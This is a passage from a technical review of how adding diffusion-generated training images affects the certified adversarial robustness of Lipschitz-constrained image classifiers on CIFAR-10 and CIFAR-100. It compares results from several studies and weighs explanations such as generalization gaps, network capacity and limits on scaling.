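| ℓ∞-dist Net | 1,600 | 57.19 / 34.00 | 62.02 / 37.53 | 1 million | 3.53 |
| SortNet with dropout | 3,000 | 53.38 / 39.72 | 53.29 / 41.32 | 10 million | 1.60 |
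| SortNet without dropout | 6,000 | 54.81 / 36.50 | 54.75 / 41.78 | 10 million | 5.28 |

Certified accuracy rose for every architecture. The table slightly overstates the benefit of the generated images, because it shows the best of three pools, chosen by test accuracy. Altstidl and colleagues estimate that a different random seed or a small change in settings can shift certified accuracy by 0.5 to 1 point.

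The largest gain in the table, 5.28 points, is measured against a weak baseline, SortNet without dropout. SortNet with dropout, trained on real images alone, certified 39.72%, and adding generated images while removing dropout improved on that by only about 2 points.

On CIFAR-100, the gains were 3.64 points for LOT, 2.49 for GloroNet and 1.11 for ℓ∞-dist Net. SortNet without dropout again started very low, rising from 9.20% to 17.28%.

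Trained on the real images alone, SortNet certified over 4 points more at 8/255 than the best IBP-based network in CTBENCH, where relaxing the IBP loss had gained almost nothing. Both networks trained on the same 50,000 images, so the number of images can't explain the difference.

### Why a wide gap leaves more to gain

The generated images helped most where the natural generalization gap was widest. This is roughly as expected, because test error is training error plus the gap, and extra images mainly narrow the gap. They can't reduce test error by more than the gap unless the fit to the training data also improves. This explanation applies only loosely, because Altstidl and colleagues compared the natural gap with the gain in certified accuracy.

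SortNet provides the clearest case, because the same network was trained with and without dropout. These are the results after 3,000 epochs:

| SortNet | Natural gap on real images | Certified, real images only | Certified, with generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| With dropout | 4.16 points | 39.72% | 41.32% |
| Without dropout | 12.89 points | 37.44% | 41.71% |

Removing dropout let the network fit its training images better. Natural training accuracy, which is test accuracy plus the gap, rose from about 58% to 69%. Without extra images, however, certified test accuracy fell by 2.3 points. Dropout had kept the gap smaller by worsening the fit, which helped overall when data were scarce. Generated images narrow the gap in another way, so with them dropout mostly worsens the fit.

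Removing dropout probably improves certified accuracy when synthetic data is available. With the same pool of generated images and the same number of epochs, the network without dropout was better in all six comparisons, by an average of about 0.9 points. Altstidl and colleagues report a gain of nearly two points, but they compare 41.71% with 39.72%, and the second network was trained without generated images.

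The second network's natural gap was 8.7 points larger than the first's, and it gained 2.7 points more certified accuracy from the generated images, which suggests a gain of about 0.3 points for each point of gap. Altstidl and colleagues fitted a line for each architecture and found similar slopes but different intercepts. You could therefore use the slope to guess how much a new network of a known architecture would gain, but the gap alone wouldn't be enough for an unknown architecture.

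### Where the rest of the gap went

According to Altstidl and colleagues, generated images nearly eliminated the natural gap in all models, even with the smallest of the three pools. Much of this reduction came from lower training accuracy rather than higher test accuracy. LOT still failed to certify 31% of the test images, and SortNet 58%.

For SortNet without dropout, the gap between training and test accuracy must have closed entirely because training accuracy fell. Its natural test accuracy after 3,000 epochs was 56.09% without generated images and at most 54.36% with them, so closing a gap of nearly 13 points required training accuracy to fall from 69% to somewhere in the fifties. The network had enough freedom to fit many details of 50,000 images but not those of a million. In terms of the two hypothetical networks from the beginning, the extra data made a network like B more like A.

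The certified accuracy of SortNet rose anyway, because more of its correct predictions got a certificate. LOT improved in a different way:

| Network | Wrong | Right, but no certificate | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOT, large, real images only | 23.4% | 12.2% | 64.4% |
| LOT, large, with generated images | 18.6% | 12.4% | 69.1% |
| SortNet without dropout, real images only | 45.2% | 18.3% | 36.5% |
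| SortNet without dropout, with generated images | 45.3% | 13.0% | 41.8% |

With the extra data, LOT classified more test images correctly and certified about the same share of those as before. SortNet's accuracy did not improve, but its margins on test images grew. Altstidl and colleagues saw the same contrast in the distributions of certified radii.

SortNet's certified accuracy rose by over 5 points while its natural test accuracy stayed the same. The two can move independently, so a closed natural gap is weak evidence that the certified gap has closed. Some of the 31% and 58% may still be a certified gap. Certifying the training images would have shown how much, and it takes one pass per image for these networks.

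### Seven doublings, five points

Adding 10 million generated images to 50,000 real ones raised LOT's certified accuracy from 64% to 69%. The training set grew by about 7.6 doublings, so a gain of 5 points per doubling would have added 38 points and taken LOT to an impossible 102%. An S-shaped curve like Prach and Lampert's, running from chance to 100% with the measured slope at 62%, would still have reached about 90%.

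Almost all of the gain also came from the first million images. The large LOT network's certified accuracy rose by about 1 point per doubling of the pool until it reached 68.93% at 1 million images. It was 69.05% with 5 million and 69.03% with 10 million. In the 2024 version of *On the Scalability of Certified Adversarial Robustness with Generated Data*, Altstidl and colleagues added pools of 50,000 to 500,000 images and confirmed that accuracy generally improves little beyond 1 million. This was largely independent of model size, whereas earlier work on adversarial training had found a different pattern.

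Prach and Lampert ran a similar experiment with up to 1 million generated images and found that the gains for Lipschitz networks of a fixed size shrank as they added images. They trained for 3,000 epochs at every dataset size, so the networks with more images also got more compute. The gains shrank even though this extra compute should have made the benefit of more data look larger than it was.

Longer training helped with the best pool but made no difference on real images alone. With that pool, the large LOT network certified 67.58% after 200 epochs, 68.66% after 400 and 69.05% after 600. The second increase was much smaller than the first, so even several thousand epochs would probably add only a percentage point or two.

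**Poor samples.** The generator learned from the same 50,000 photographs as the classifier. It can vary and recombine what they contain, but if they include no picture of a certain breed of dog, it cannot learn what that breed looks like. A million generated images therefore add less information than a million new photographs would, and Prach and Lampert measured their 5 points on photographs. They mention the lower quality of generated images as a possible cause.

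One of their results suggests that this isn't the whole explanation. They also used the extra images to train a randomized smoothing classifier, which uses an ordinary network without a Lipschitz constraint, and its estimated robust accuracy continued to scale very well. If the images had no more information to add, its accuracy should have levelled off too.

**Too little capacity.** In Altstidl and colleagues' experiments, larger networks helped only modestly. LOT with 10, 20 and 40 layers reached certified accuracies of 68.07%, 68.66% and 69.05% after 600 epochs with the best pool. However, Hu and colleagues had found with LiResNet that depth is a poor way to add capacity to Lipschitz networks, and their own results with another design look quite different.

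### A larger network gains three times as much

Hu and colleagues added eight wide orthogonal layers to LiResNet and trained it on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with several mixtures of real and generated images. They also scored each generated image with a separate classifier and discarded the fifth with the lowest scores. The older of their two generators, IDDPM, produces somewhat less realistic images than EDM, the type that Altstidl and colleagues used. The table gives certified accuracy at 36/255:

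| Generator | Filtered | Real : generated | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1 : 0 | 69.2% | 39.0% |
| IDDPM | no | 1 : 1 | 75.6% | 46.5% |
| IDDPM | yes | 1 : 1 | 75.9% | 47.6% |
| EDM | no | 1 : 1 | 76.1% | 47.3% |
| EDM | yes | 1 : 1 | 76.5% | 48.5% |
| EDM | yes | 1 : 2 | 77.1% | 49.2% |
| EDM | yes | 1 : 3 | 78.1% | 50.1% |
| EDM | yes | 0 : 1 | 75.4% | 47.6% |

In total, generated images added 8.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 11.1 on CIFAR-100. The large GloroNet in Altstidl and colleagues' study, which belongs to the same family, gained 2.9 points on CIFAR-10. The recipes are otherwise fairly similar, with the same type of generator and 75% generated images per batch in one and 70% in the other. The most obvious difference is network size. GloroNet had 18 blocks with 256 channels, while Hu and colleagues used 12 blocks with 512 channels, plus the eight additional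 layers of 2,048 neurons each.

The extra layers may be useless without the extra images. The network with these layers certified 69.2% when trained on real images alone, and *LipNeXt* reports 69.8% for a LiResNet without generated images. When both networks were trained with generated images, the added orthogonal layers raised certified accuracy from 70.0% to 75.6%. The figures come from different papers with different settings, so they are only suggestive, but we would expect this pattern if 50,000 images were too few to make use of the added capacity and a million were too many for the smaller network.

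Outside knowledge may explain part of the gain. Hu and colleagues scored the generated images with a classifier that had trained on 940 million other pictures before they adapted it to each dataset, so its scores contain information that no CIFAR-10 image provides. The ablation suggests that this matters little. Filtering added 0.3 to 0.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.1 to 1.2 on CIFAR-100, where the generator more often produces images that don't match their intended class. Hu and colleagues tested the filter only at a ratio of 1:1, so its effect might be somewhat larger at 1:3, but it is unlikely to account for most of the 8.9 points. Altstidl and colleagues avoided the problem by drawing their 1 million images at random instead of using the ready-made selection of the most confidently classified ones.

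Better image quality had a similarly small effect. Switching from IDDPM to EDM added about half a point on CIFAR-10 and just under a point on CIFAR-100.

The last row is rather surprising, because certified accuracy was 6 points higher for a network trained only on generated images than for one trained only on real photographs. Altstidl and colleagues also found that generated images alone were better than real images alone. Variety seems to matter more here than whether the images are real. Real images still contributed something that generated ones lacked, because mixtures of the two did better than either alone.

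Hu and colleagues attribute the benefit to underfitting. They argue that a Lipschitz network uses much of its capacity to memorize hard images, such as outliers and images close to the decision boundary. Generated images are easier on average, judging by how quickly training accuracy rises on them, so the network can use more of its capacity to learn a robust boundary for typical images. This might be true, but they didn't test it directly, for example by removing the hardest real images. They also report that training on generated images alone leads to overfitting, which is odd if the network can't fit its data. Prach and Lampert's explanation, that the images narrow the generalization gap, accounts for the same gains and is consistent with this overfitting, but it needs a capacity limit to explain why the gains stop.

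The best of these networks can't be certified on 22% of the test images. Loose certificates account for at most 4 of those 22 percentage points, because the network's accuracy under a standard set of attacks was only 82.3%.

None of these experiments shows whether the network's capacity or a lack of new information in the generated images limits the gains. One could test this by training the same large Lipschitz network once with a million generated images and once with a million new photographs. If the photographs helped much more, the limit would lie in the generator. Carmon and colleagues' half a million photographs would be a good start.

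### Generated images and interval bounds

All the gains above come from networks trained without interval bounds in the loss. Altstidl and colleagues (2024) also tried generated images with a bound-propagation method by De Palma and colleagues, who developed MTL-IBP. The images made its performance much worse, and Altstidl and colleagues concluded that such methods are a poor choice for scaling with data.

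This partly agrees with the over-regularization diagnosis. Under that diagnosis, an underfitted network should stop improving when it gets more images, but it shouldn't get severely worse. The drop may occur because real images make up only part of each batch, so a network that already fits them badly trains on them less. It may also occur because bound-based training depends on schedules for the radius and the loss weights, and settings that work for real images may not suit the mixture.

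Altstidl and colleagues describe these results as initial, and results from one method are weak evidence about a whole family. A fair test would retune the schedules for each pool and report certified accuracy on the real training images before and after adding the extra data. If training accuracy stayed low and test accuracy didn't improve, over-regularization would be the most likely explanation.

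### How far more data can go

In the line of work that includes the 2024 paper by Altstidl and colleagues, certified accuracy did not rise steadily with the number of generated images. ℓ∞-dist Net certified 37.53% with 1 million generated images, 37.20% with 5 million and 37.03% with 10 million, and the other architectures were roughly flat over the same range. Brau and colleagues cite that paper for the benefit of generated data in their 2026 tutorial, but these results don't support their claim that certified accuracy improves "monotonically in the number of generated samples". They also describe generated data as effective but unlikely to scale indefinitely, and note that later Lipschitz networks, including BRONet and LipNeXt, benefit from it too.

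Adversarial training has used much more extra data, because it doesn't have to keep a network provable. Brau and colleagues report that the best empirical result on CIFAR-10, by Bartoldson and colleagues (2024), used 300 million different generated images and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. That many images amounts to 12.5 doublings of the original training set. The network reached 74% accuracy under attack.

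Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted a scaling law for how robust accuracy grows with training resources. Under this law, accuracy levels off at about 90%. Getting from 74% to that plateau would take on the order of 10³⁰ operations, about a billion times the compute needed to reach 74%. That is an average gain of less than 2 points for every tenfold increase in compute. This estimate extrapolates over nine orders of magnitude and assumes current techniques, so a better generator or training method could change it considerably. The law also does not directly predict certified accuracy, where the gains from generated images have so far levelled off much earlier.
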